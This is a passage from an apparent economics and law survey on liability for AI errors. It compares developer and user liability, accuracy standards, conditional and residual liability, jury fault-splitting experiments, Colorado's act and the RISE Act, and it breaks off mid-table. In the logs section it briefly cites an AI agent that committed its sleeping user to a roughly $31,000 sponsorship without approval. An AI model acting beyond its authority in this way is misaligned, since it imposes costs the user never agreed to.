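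The difficulty is that the user must bear enough of the loss to exert judgment. Suppose a risky decision does harm of 20 if the prediction is wrong. Whether or not the prediction is right, the decision has an even chance of bringing the user 4, and otherwise brings nothing. Judgment costs 0.2 and leads the user to drop half of the risky decisions. When the prediction behind a dropped decision was wrong, the user avoids damages of 20s but gives up an average gain of 2. To a user who believes that the AI is right 95% of the time, judgment is therefore worth

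0.5 × 0.05 × (20s − 2),

which covers its cost if s is at least 0.5. A user who knew that the true accuracy was 90% would exert judgment at any share above 0.3. One who believed it was 98% would not do so at any share. Under full developer liability, s is zero and the expression is negative, so the user never exerts judgment.

Obidzinski and Oytana conclude that users should pay the smallest share of the damages that still leads them to exercise judgment, and the developer should pay the rest. With the figures above, and holding accuracy fixed, each pays half. The developer should pay everything if no share would lead users to exercise judgment, or if their judgment is worth less than the extra accuracy that full developer liability would bring.

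### When a larger developer share makes users try harder

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) revises the 2022 model. Full user liability is still best when users do not overtrust the algorithm. When they do, giving the developer a larger share of the damages can increase the user's effort, although in the 2022 model it could only discourage judgment.

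The 2025 model differs from the 2022 model in two assumptions. The user now chooses how much effort to make, instead of only whether to exert judgment, and may either underrate or overrate improvements in accuracy, instead of always underrating them.

In the newer version, the user's effort depends on their share of the loss multiplied by the error rate they expect. Suppose a fully liable user expects 5% of predictions to be wrong. If the law moves a tenth of the loss to the developer, the user's effort falls unless the AI becomes less accurate and the user comes to expect an error rate above about 5.6%.

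A developer might respond to more liability by selling a less accurate system for two reasons. First, if users overrate improvements, they pay too much for accuracy under full user liability, and the developer invests more than the improvements are worth. A developer that pays part of the damages gives more weight to the improvements' real effect. Second, users make less effort when a system becomes more accurate, which costs the developer money once it shares the loss. Neither reason applies in the 2022 version, where users never overrate improvements and a slight rise in accuracy does not make a user who exerts judgment any less thorough.

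The two results are compatible because the 2025 result concerns a small shift away from full user liability. If the developer pays all the damages, the user makes no effort in either version.

The shift is clearly good if it reduces excessive accuracy and increases effort that was too low. If users underrate improvements, accuracy was already too low, and giving the developer a larger share could raise it or lower it further. Underrating seems more common for systems that are already good. A user who believes a 90% accurate system is 95% accurate sees room for only five points of improvement when there are really ten, so on average that user must underrate improvements. The surprising result is therefore possible but a weak basis for policy.

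Both versions also assume that the user always acts on a favourable prediction, unless judgment shows that there is nothing to gain, and never acts on an unfavourable one. A user who distrusted the system therefore could not ignore it. Each user buys at most one prediction, so neither version covers overuse. Obidzinski and Oytana report that Miceli and Segerson, who let the quantity vary, found in 2021 that full producer liability is best in a competitive market where consumers misjudge the risk.

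Some users instead underrate the AI. Under full user liability, they make too much effort and may pay so little for the system that nobody develops it. Obidzinski and Oytana cite research in which radiologists relied too little on AI predictions and managers relied on them too much, so a single split for all professions would suit some badly.

In 2022, the two economists expected the right split to require less information than a negligence rule for developers, because the split depends only on the user's willingness to exert judgment. By 2025 they were more cautious, because a lawmaker would also need to know how much users overrate the system and whether its perceived accuracy rises faster than its actual accuracy.

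### How jurors divide the blame

In the United States, a jury often sets the shares by assigning each party a percentage of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reports an experiment in which 199 American participants acted as jurors. Each judged two of four cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

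About 36% of the participants whose answers passed an attention check had blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them started with identical figures for the manuscript case, in which an editor gave an author's unpublished work to an AI system. They then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
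| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company, the second scaled up the other three shares in proportion, and the third raised the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the company's. In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that blamed the AI (73%), some of that blame moved to the user, the victim or both. Many of these jurors had only scaled up the other shares in proportion, as the second juror did. After allowing for this, the figure was 27%.

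The lower figure better measures whether jurors treat the company leniently. But the company's incentive depends on the share it expects to pay, and proportional scaling also gives it a smaller share than the first juror's 55%. Differences between individual jurors matter less, because a developer that faces many claims will respond to the average.

Assigning part of the blame to the victim weakens the incentives of the company and the user. Under the third juror's division, they bear only 75% of the loss between them. That could be worthwhile if the victim could have prevented the harm, and in some of the experiment's cases the victim had been careless. In the standard example, the victim could not have prevented it, so reducing the victim's compensation only weakens the other two parties' incentives to check outputs and make them accurate.

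The participants also answered alone, without deliberating or receiving a judge's full instructions. Real juries might correct some of these shifts or agree to keep them.

### When one defendant cannot pay

A jury's percentages of fault do not always determine who pays. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any defendant at fault, who must then try to recover the rest from the others. In the study's example of a $100,000 loss, a defendant with 1% of the fault could owe $99,000, after a deduction for the victim's own 1%.

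The choice between several liability and joint and several liability affects incentives when the user cannot pay its full share. Suppose no check works, and a jury assigns 75% of a $10,000 loss to the user and 25% to the developer, but the user can pay only $3,000. Under several liability, the third party receives $5,500. The developer bears a quarter of the harm, so it does not make the $30 improvement, which would save it only $25. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $7,000 and the third party receives the full $10,000. The improvement now saves the developer $70, so the developer makes it, and the total cost falls from $200 a draft to $130. Joint and several liability does not give the user any more reason to check, because the user still pays no more than it has.

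Many American states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold, most often 50% or 51%. A small change in a jury's figures can then greatly change what a developer owes. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the shares, and the 64% total exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the employer was jointly and severally liable. If courts treated an AI as its deployer's employee, the AI's share could push the deployer over a threshold in the same way.

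Jurors who knew about a threshold might adjust their findings to get the victim paid. In the experiment's last stage, some participants learned about a threshold rule and saw on a calculator what each party would pay. They moved a share across the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not learned about a rule. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to recover anything, and otherwise repeated their reasoning. Across all the rules tested, the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the estimate was 6.8 points, and the data were consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 15 points.

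*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect victims when jurors shift blame from the AI to a user who cannot pay, but not when jurors shift it to the victims themselves. It also would not cover the residual loss that occurs despite reasonable care.

The EU's new product liability directive already makes "economic operators", such as manufacturers and importers, jointly and severally liable if more than one of them is responsible for the same damage. That group does not include doctors or other professional users.

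### Colorado's relative-fault rule

Colorado has enacted a split between developers and users. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. It replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes tools that only assist a human decision-maker. California's parallel rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment.

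If someone sues under Colorado law for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court must divide liability between the developer and the "deployer", meaning the user, according to their relative fault. The act does not create new joint and several liability, so a victim may go partly unpaid if one of the two is insolvent and existing law does not make the other cover the shortfall. The act also does not reduce the award for the victim's own fault unless existing law already does. The developer is liable only for uses of the system that it intended, advertised, configured or otherwise provided for.

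The act also voids contract terms that shift a developer's or user's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. This prevents a developer with a strong market position from requiring users to cover all its damages, which would amount to user liability. But it also blocks useful terms, such as a developer's promise to cover the user's damages, like the one Microsoft made over copyright. If no check works and a court would put 75% of the loss on the user, such a promise would lower the total in the standard example from $200 to $130. Both parties can still buy insurance.

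The legislature dropped the earlier law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability provisions may lead companies to adopt such measures anyway. That seems plausible, since an employer that has tested a hiring tool for bias can more easily argue that most of the fault lies elsewhere.

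Relative fault can give stronger incentives than a fixed split, because taking care reduces a party's share as well as the harm. Suppose a check costs $50, and a court would assign 40% of the loss to a firm that checked and 80% to a firm that did not. On the original system, a firm pays $66 a draft if it checks ($50 for the check and $16 in damages) and $160 if it doesn't. With a fixed share of 40%, it would still pay $66 if it checked, but only $80 if it didn't.

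Dividing damages by relative fault works only if the court can tell which firm checked. Colorado's act gives people harmed by a decision a right to "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output. Users must also keep records for three years, but, as with the EU's oversight duty, records are better evidence that a procedure was followed than that the reviewer paid attention. If the court cannot tell who checked, it has to assign the same share to careful and careless users, which turns relative fault into a fixed split.

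## Rules that shift the loss according to who took care

Colorado's relative-fault rule adjusts each party's share of the loss to its conduct, but neither party pays the whole loss. The law can instead put the whole loss on one party, depending on how each behaved. A party that would pay the whole loss if it were careless then has a strong reason to take care, even if it usually pays nothing.

### An accuracy standard for the developer

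Suppose the law sets a minimum accuracy for an AI system. The developer pays for all the harm if the system falls short, and the user pays if the system meets the standard, however carefully the user checked its output. This differs from the safer-design test for defects, which leaves third parties to bear the losses from errors made by a system that passes.

In the standard example, the best legal standard depends on k, the cost of a check. If k is below $90, the standard should allow the original 2% error rate. The developer then spends nothing, and the firm checks because it is liable for every error that gets through. The total is k + $40 a draft. If k is above $90, the standard should require a 1% error rate. The developer complies, because the improvement costs $30 a draft and ignoring the standard would cost $200 in damages. The firm can therefore count on the improvement even though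 it cannot see the system's accuracy. Checking the improved system would save the firm only $80 a draft, which is less than k, so it sends the drafts out unread and the total is $130. At every k, the total is the lower of k + $40 and $130, which is the best attainable result.

The firm also produces the right number of drafts, because it bears the residual loss. With the AI priced per draft, the yearly net gains are:

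| Cost of a check | User liability | Developer liability | Accuracy standard, user pays the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $120,000 | $91,000 | $120,000 |
| $120 | $72,000 | $91,000 | $91,000 |
| No check works | $50,000 | $91,000 | $91,000 |

Under this rule, a flat subscription lowers the net gain in the last two rows only to $90,000, compared with $70,000 under developer liability. The firm ignores the $30 cost of accuracy when it decides whether to produce another draft, but it still counts the $100 of expected damages.

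Obidzinski and Oytana found in 2022 that such a rule generally restores the best outcome even when users overtrust the AI. Under an accuracy standard, the developer has to make the required investment whatever its customers believe. Users have the strongest reason to exercise judgment because they stand to bear the whole loss. With the figures used for shared damages, a user who pays half the loss exercises judgment only if they expect at least 5% of predictions to be wrong, but that threshold falls to about 2.2% for a user who pays all of it.

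The rule can still fail when users severely overtrust a system. A user who believes that a 90% accurate system is 98% accurate skips a judgment that costs 0.2 and is actually worth 0.9. Requiring a more accurate system would only make that user more confident. The developer may also sell a system that does more harm than good, because overtrusting users will pay more for it than it is worth.

### Setting the standard

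The standard can also determine whether the user checks. If k is between $80 and $160, a liable firm checks the original system but not the improved one. Obidzinski and Oytana describe a similar choice between a low standard that keeps users attentive and a high one that makes their effort unnecessary.

To decide correctly whether to require the $30 improvement, a court needs the same facts about checking and accuracy as it would to set the best fixed shares. Always requiring the improvement would waste at most $10 a draft, compared with up to $70 for never requiring it. The waste is limited to $10 because the firm would still check the improved system whenever k was below $80. With these figures, a court that is unsure about k should require the improvement.

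A standard can still be far too high. If meeting it cost $300 a draft, the developer would rather pay damages. The developer would make the $30 improvement to reduce those damages, but the firm would stop checking because it would no longer be liable. The total would be $130 at every k, as under developer liability.

Obidzinski and Oytana see two further obstacles. Developers may misjudge a vague legal standard, which is likely in a field that changes quickly. Courts may also struggle to establish how much a developer invested, or whether a wrong prediction came from careless development, biased training data or misuse. A court could partly avoid the second obstacle by looking at the measured error rate instead of the investment. About 1,000 test cases with known answers would usually distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1% rate. The cases would have to resemble the firm's own work, so a general-purpose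 model would need many such tests.

### Protecting developers that disclose

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Senate in June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to make disclosures, but its AI would not have to meet any particular standard of accuracy.

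To qualify, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the system's behaviour and a "model card" describing its evaluation methods and the system's performance. It would also have to tell professionals about known limitations and failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode, and could be liable for later harm caused by a missed update. The immunity would override state law, except for claims such as fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

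The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *RISE Act of 2025*. Its starting date, 1 December 2025, has passed, and it will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

For output that professionals can check, disclosure might make an accuracy standard unnecessary. De Chiara and colleagues showed that if users can see a system's accuracy and must pay for the harm it causes, they will pay for worthwhile improvements. But the bill's model cards may not give users enough information. A card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers, but it would not have to give the error rate for a particular firm's kind of work.

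The bill works less well for errors that no check would find. In a press release, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office said professionals would still have a legal duty to verify the AI's output and stand behind their advice. But professionals are generally liable only for negligence, so if no reasonable check would have found the error, the professional owes nothing, the developer is immune and the client bears the loss. The professional would then have no reason to pay extra for a better system, however much the developer disclosed.

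The bill defines a professional as someone who exercises "independent professional judgment" when using tools such as AI, which could narrow the immunity. A patient might argue that a doctor who approved the AI's output unread exercised no judgment, so the developer is not immune. If courts agreed, developers would face claims when users failed to check the output but would be immune when users checked it.

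### The user pays unless it checked

De Chiara and colleagues study the reverse arrangement, in which the developer pays for the harm if the user checked the AI's output, and the user pays if they did not.

Users check too much under this rule (Remark 4), because a check relieves them of all the damages, including those for errors it misses. In the standard example, checking the original system averts $160 of harm but saves the firm $200. If a check costs $180, the firm checks, and the total cost is $220 a draft, $20 more than if nobody took any precautions.

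The developer never makes the $30 improvement. If the firm checks, the improvement saves the developer only $20, and if the firm doesn't check, the developer owes nothing. The rule does better in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, where the developer can also make smaller improvements. With their illustrative figures, and the user's loss of reputation d at 4, the net value of each use is:

| Baseline accuracy | User liability | Developer liability | Conditional, result of check provable | Conditional, only the act provable |
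|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | Not sold | 0.31 | Not sold |
| 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 1.12 | 0.99 | 1.19 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.85 |

The last two columns differ in what a court can establish. If it can establish what the check found, a user who finds a hallucination and takes the risk anyway remains liable, so the user doesn't take the risk. The developer pays for losses from hallucinations that checks miss, which gives it a reason to raise accuracy slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. If the court can establish only that a check took place, the user checks, ignores the result and takes the risk, because the developer will pay. The developer then invests as much in accuracy as it would under developer liability, but the checks are wasted.

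A user with more reputation to lose (for example, if d is 20) would choose the safe option for their own sake after finding a hallucination. The court would then need to know only that they had checked.

If users can prove that they checked, user liability can still be the best of the three rules under the four conditions in Proposition 4. Checking must be worth its cost, the baseline accuracy must be in the range where a liable user would check, the user must have little reputation at stake, and the user must be unable to prove the result of the check. De Chiara and colleagues say these conditions may not be hard to meet. To escape liability, a user with little reputation at stake would have to prove both that they checked and that they found nothing wrong, and the litigation could be very expensive.

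Conditional liability also lets the developers of accurate systems avoid liability. Above an accuracy of about 0.93, a user in this example would rather accept the small risk of paying damages than pay for a check, even if the result is provable. The developer then owes nothing and has no reason to improve the system further, whereas developer liability would give it a reason.

Some users check only to shed liability. Suppose a routine treatment is harmful in one case in ten, so a doctor would give it even without advice, and an AI with an accuracy of 0.75 recommends it. No check will change the doctor's decision, but if a check finds nothing wrong, the developer pays any damages instead of the doctor. With the other figures unchanged, a check that catches 20% of hallucinations is worth 0.25 to the doctor, and one that catches 80% is worth only 0.06. Either check costs 0.2, so the doctor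 would make only the poorer one.

When no check can verify the output, the result depends on what a court accepts as a check. If the court accepts only an effective check, the firm cannot avoid liability, so the rule works like user liability and the total cost is $200 a draft. If the court accepts a useless check that costs less than $100, the firm performs it, which makes the developer liable, and the developer improves the system. The total cost is then $130 a draft, as under developer liability, plus k, the cost of the useless check.

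### Logs as evidence

Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that courts should treat the log of a user's interaction with an AI as the main evidence of where a task went wrong. In one example, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and while he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. A log could show what he had asked for and whether the agent sought his approval for the payment.

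Logs are good evidence of what a user asked for and what the AI displayed, but they are weaker evidence of careful checking, as other records are. The result of a check is even harder to prove, because a user who found an error and went ahead anyway has a reason not to record it.

If a check moves the damages from the user to the developer, a developer that stores the log benefits when evidence of a check goes missing, while a user that stores it benefits from recording checks that never took place. Yao would make logging part of the developer's duty of care. Under conditional liability, courts would also need to presume that the user checked if the developer cannot produce the log. An outside company could also keep a dated copy, which would make later changes easier to detect.

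False records do less damage under conditional liability than under ordinary user negligence. In the earlier example, a firm spent $5 ticking a "reviewed" box instead of $50 on a real check, and the total cost was $205 a draft. Under conditional liability, the same tick makes the developer liable, so the developer improves the system and the total falls to $135. That is still more than the $90 total with a real check.

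### Manufacturer residual liability

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a rule for robots that operate with some human control. Operators and victims bear the losses caused by their own negligence. If both took due care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. An example is a surgical robot that mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and removes it. The manufacturer would also pay when a robot fails in circumstances nobody foresaw.

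Manufacturer residual liability differs from conditional liability mainly in that due care need not include a check. Suppose k is $120 and the court sets due care on the assumption that the developer has made every worthwhile improvement. The firm then has no duty to check. The developer is liable for errors in unread drafts, so it makes the improvement, and the total is $130. If k is $50, due care includes a check, so the firm checks and the total is $90. Manufacturer residual liability therefore also achieves the best attainable total at every k, if the court sets due care correctly and can tell whether the firm met it. The same assumption about the developer works badly under ordinary user negligence, where the developer is never liable.

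Guerra and colleagues treat research as a lasting precaution, because a manufacturer can use a safer design in every robot once it has developed it. In simplified form, expected harm is E/r, where r is spending on research and E rises in proportion to use. The manufacturer minimises r + E/r, which is also society's total cost of research and harm, so it spends the square root of E on research. If use quadruples, the manufacturer doubles its research spending and the expected harm per use halves.

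The rule applies well to output that no check can verify. Guerra and colleagues exclude fully autonomous robots because an operator with no control cannot take precautions. Similarly, a firm that cannot detect errors cannot be negligent for missing them, so the developer pays for everything and the total is $130. A court could still find the firm negligent for choosing an unsuitable system.

Overtrust is a bigger problem. If the firm believes the original system's error rate is 0.5%, it expects to pay $50 a draft in damages, so it skips a $60 check. The firm is negligent and the developer owes nothing, although the total has risen to $200. The developer therefore benefits when its customers trust the system too much. Under an accuracy standard, a court that knew about the overtrust could require the improvement, which would reduce the total to $130.

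### Making both parties pay in full

*On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shavell, 2019) proposes separating what injurers pay from what victims receive. Suppose two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000. If each compensates the other, each still bears $25,000, the same as with no liability, although the accident cost society $50,000. Shavell would have each owner bear their own loss and pay another $25,000 to the state. Each owner then faces the full $50,000 when choosing how safe a car to buy and how far to travel. The result is the same if manufacturers pay the state and recover the money through a charge per mile.

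Together, the owners bear $100,000 for a $50,000 accident. Shavell explains that this does not distort their choices, because they are strangers who decide separately. If they decided jointly, they would spend too much on safety and travel too little.

AI developers sell to the firms that use their systems. If the firm compensates the third party in full and the developer pays the same amount to the state, the court does not need to know whether the firm checked or how accurate the system was. When a check costs less than $80, the firm checks and the developer doesn't improve the system. When a check costs more than $160, or no check works, the firm doesn't check and the developer improves the system. Both parties make the best choices in these cases. Between $80 and $160, the result depends on which system the firm expects. If a check costs $120, for example, the total can be $130 or $160.

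The developer passes its payments on to the firm in the price, so the firm pays for the harm twice. If no check works, each draft costs the firm $30 for accuracy, $100 in damages and another $100 for the developer's payment to the state. The firm produces 425 drafts instead of 675, and the net gain falls from about $91,000 to $79,000. If a $50 check is available, the second payment is $40 and reduces the net gain by about $2,000. The double payment discourages use most when users cannot verify the output, because more errors get through. With a flat subscription, the firm would ignore the second payment when deciding whether to produce each draft, and would produce 750 drafts for a net gain of $90,000.

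If the developer and the firm could observe each other's care and bargain over it, they would also take too much care. At k = $120, they would agree both to improve the system and to check it, because each remaining error costs them $20,000 combined. The total cost would be $170 a draft instead of $130.

Guerra and colleagues object that victims have no reason to sue if the damages go to the state. In the AI version above, the third party can still sue the firm for compensation, but somebody has to tell the state that the developer owes a second payment. The firm and the developer would both prefer to settle quietly, and an error in a report is easier to hide than a car crash.

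### What a court has to observe

The rules differ in what a court must do to apply them. The totals below assume that the court can establish the facts in the second column and correctly sets any standard the rule requires.

| Rule | What the court must establish about care | $50 check | $120 check | No check works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy standard, user pays the rest | The system's error rate | $90 | $130 | $130 |
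| User pays unless it checked | Whether the user checked, and sometimes what it found | $90 | $160 | $200 |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Whether the user took due care | $90 | $130 | $130 |
| Both pay in full | Nothing | $90 | $130 or $160 | $130, with too little use |

An accuracy standard and manufacturer residual liability do equally well in the table, but they differ if checking cannot be proved. If a real check costs $50 but a $5 tick is enough to show due care, the total cost is $135 a draft under manufacturer residual liability. It is still $90 under the accuracy standard, because the firm pays for any error it misses, whatever its records show.

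The facts needed for an accuracy standard are also easier to reuse. One set of tests can establish a system's error rate for every firm doing the same kind of work, while a court has to investigate a user's checking separately in each lawsuit. The main difficulty is that the right standard depends on the cost of a check, so the same model might have to meet a higher standard in a hospital than in a law firm.

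## When liability does not reach the person who could prevent the error

The comparisons so far assume that whoever owes damages pays them, and that whoever pays also decides how much care to take. In practice, a user may have too little money to pay, a contract may shift the damages to someone else, an employee may do the checking while the employer bears the loss, or an insurer may cover the whole claim.

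In the standard example, a check lowers the chance of a costly error by 1.6 percentage points, from 2% to 0.4%. A check is therefore worth k to someone only if they would lose at least k ÷ 0.016 from an error, which is $3,125 for a $50 check and $7,500 for a $120 check. The loss can be damages, a client or a bonus.

### Users who cannot pay

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything it has. Such an injurer takes too little care and engages in the risky activity too often.

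Suppose the firm in the standard example is strictly liable but can pay only $3,000 of each $10,000 claim. An unread draft costs it $60 in expected damages, and a checked draft costs it k + $12. The firm therefore checks only if k is below $48, although checking benefits society whenever k is below $160. If k is $50, the firm sends its drafts out unread, and third parties bear $140 of the $200 expected harm from each draft. It also produces 850 drafts, because each costs it only $60. The net gain to society is about $25,000, compared with $120,000 for a firm that can pay in full.

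Negligence works better than strict liability for this firm. Skipping the $50 check would still cost it $60 in expected damages, but if it checks, it owes nothing for the errors it misses. It therefore checks, and the net gain is $118,000. Shavell explains that due care removes liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability. The advantage here is limited to checks that cost between $48 and $60, and it disappears if a court accepts a ticked box as proof of checking.

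*On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that strict liability does better than negligence when care costs money instead of effort. Victims can't collect money already spent on care, so care is effectively cheaper for a strictly liable injurer. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that this matters less when accidents are unlikely. In the standard example, the effect raises the $48 threshold by only 19 cents, so negligence still does better.

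The calculation assumes the firm can pay $3,000 for every claim, which favors both rules. If the firm has only $3,000, the first costly error bankrupts it. A firm that sends out 1,000 drafts a year is almost certain to make at least one costly error even if it checks them all. Checking them would cost $50,000 and reduce its expected damages by about $55. Its owners' only reason to check would be to stay in business.

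### Making the developer cover the shortfall

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) ask who should pay when a gun owner or a driver injures a stranger. They argue that consumers should bear all the damages if they can pay in full, and that otherwise they should pay what they can and the manufacturer should pay the rest. This "residual-manufacturer liability" differs from the similarly named rule that Guerra and colleagues propose, under which the manufacturer pays when everyone else took due care.

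Under Hay and Spier's rule, the poor firm still doesn't make a $50 check. The developer pays the other $7,000 of each claim, as it does under joint and several liability, so it improves the system, which brings the total down to $130 a draft. The price of the AI rises to cover the improvement and the developer's damages, and the firm produces 675 drafts instead of 850. The net gain is about $91,000. It falls short of $120,000 by the value of the checks the firm doesn't make, a loss Hay and Spier regard as unavoidable when users cannot pay.

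Their proof assumes that buyers can see how safe the product is. The example does not need that assumption, because the developer's own share of the damages is enough to justify the improvement.

The rule can do harm when users differ and the developer cannot tell them apart. Suppose no check works and users cannot pay any damages. Half of 1,000 drafts are worth $50 each and carry $10 each in expected harm, and the other half are worth $300 each and carry $200 each in expected harm. To cover average damages, the developer would have to charge $105 per draft. Nobody would pay that for a $50 draft, so only the more dangerous drafts remain and the price rises to $200. The net gain is $50,000, compared with $70,000 if the developer had owed nothing and users had produced all the drafts. Hay and Spier prove that their rule does better than consumer liability when the more harmful users are also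 more sensitive to price. When they are less sensitive, as here, it can do better or worse.

### When the developer cannot pay

A leading AI company can pay thousands of $10,000 claims. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan addresses harm large enough to bankrupt even such a company, and prefers negligence to strict liability partly because such harm is possible. In one illustration, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and shows the expected costs.

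| Programme | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4,000 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger programmes, because extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer was not at fault.

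The figures support this for the advanced programme only. If a court treats that programme as due care, complying costs $50 million, which is less than the $60 million the developer would otherwise expect to lose. If the court requires the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million, so the developer chooses the basic programme and risks bankruptcy. The stricter requirement therefore produces a worse programme than requiring the advanced one would. Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation before release, and on these figures that may be the only way to secure the comprehensive programme.

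### Contracts between developer and user

A contract between a developer and a user does not bind the third party, who can still sue whichever of them the law makes liable. But the contract can determine which of them ultimately pays. One common way to do this is through an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's damages.

If the developer and the user can both pay, and each can see how careful the other is, an indemnity only moves money between them. Together they bear the whole loss, so they gain by agreeing on the cheapest precautions and adjusting the price. When care is hidden, the indemnity also determines who has a reason to be careful. If the law makes the developer liable but the developer's terms require the user to reimburse it, the effect is the same as making the user liable. The indemnity lowers the total cost from $130 a draft to $90 if a check costs $50, but raises it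 from $130 to $200 if no check works.

A good argument for letting the parties decide the terms is that well-informed firms would choose the right ones for each kind of output. A firm that can check for $50 would rather reimburse the developer, at a cost of $90 a draft, than pay $130 for a system whose developer bears the damages. A firm that cannot check would prefer to pay the $130.

The argument fails if the firm overtrusts the AI. A firm that believes the error rate is 0.5% expects reimbursement to cost it $50 a draft even if it never checks. It therefore chooses reimbursement over a price of $130, but reimbursement actually costs it $200. The argument also fails for third parties if the law makes only the user liable and the user cannot pay. The developer then has no reason to offer an indemnity that would cost it more than the user will pay for it.

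If the user is already liable, a notice telling users to verify the output does not change who pays for errors. It can still be useful if it corrects overtrust, though it cannot make an ineffective check work. A clause limiting what the user can recover from the developer has a larger effect. Suppose no check works, the firm pays $20,000 a year for the AI, and the contract caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. On 1,000 drafts, the firm can expect about $200,000 in claims with the original system and $100,000 with the improved one. The developer pays $20,000 in either case, so it would gain nothing by spending $30,000 on the improvement. The cap weakens the developer's incentive to prevent errors, as a lack of assets would.

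A promise to pay is also worth less if the client may be unable to prove a failure. Bauer (2026) calculates in *Three Ceilings* that if clients can prove 85% of failures, the seller must promise about $11,800 to cover a $10,000 loss on average. If the client's reviewer uses AI with the same blind spots as the seller's, the provable share could fall to 51% in one of Bauer's scenarios, and the seller would have to promise about $19,600.

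The seller may not have that much money, and a court may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the loss. Bauer puts the American limit at roughly the loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, and Bauer assumes that they would enforce between 1.2 and 4 times the loss. American sellers therefore have little room to promise larger payments for failures that clients can prove in order to make up for failures that they cannot prove.

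The prospect of repeat business can lead a seller to check answers even without an enforceable promise. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from AI developers, check them in private and resell them. A customer who receives a hallucination leaves for good. The companies do no checking in one-off dealings, but they do check when future business matters enough, and they check more if a larger share of customers has a lot to lose.

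In the standard example, a client's future business would have to be worth more than $3,125 to justify a $50 check. But in Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, the customer both suffers the error and notices it. A landlord who rejects a good tenant because of a false AI report may never learn of the mistake and so have no reason to change supplier.

### The employee who does the checking

A firm that owes damages usually leaves the checking to employees, who bear the effort but only a small part of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model an employee who chooses how much work to give to an AI and how thoroughly to check it. Let d be the probability of giving a task to the AI and s the effort spent on checking. The task succeeds with probability

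(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w,

where p_w is the employee's own success rate, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that a check finds an AI error. An employee who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

The employee's payoff is linear in d, so the employee does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight change in the employee's skill or in the AI can switch them from doing all the work by hand to sending out the AI's work unchecked.

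In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The employee gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the firm gains 14 and loses 12. The firm also bears 30% of the cost of the employee's effort. The table uses these figures to show the firm's payoff per task, after any bonus, for two employees who are poor checkers. A full check costs either of them 1 in effort and finds 22% of the AI's errors. Doing the task by hand costs the slower employee 1.5 and the quicker one 1.25.

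| | Slower employee | Quicker employee |
|---|---|---|
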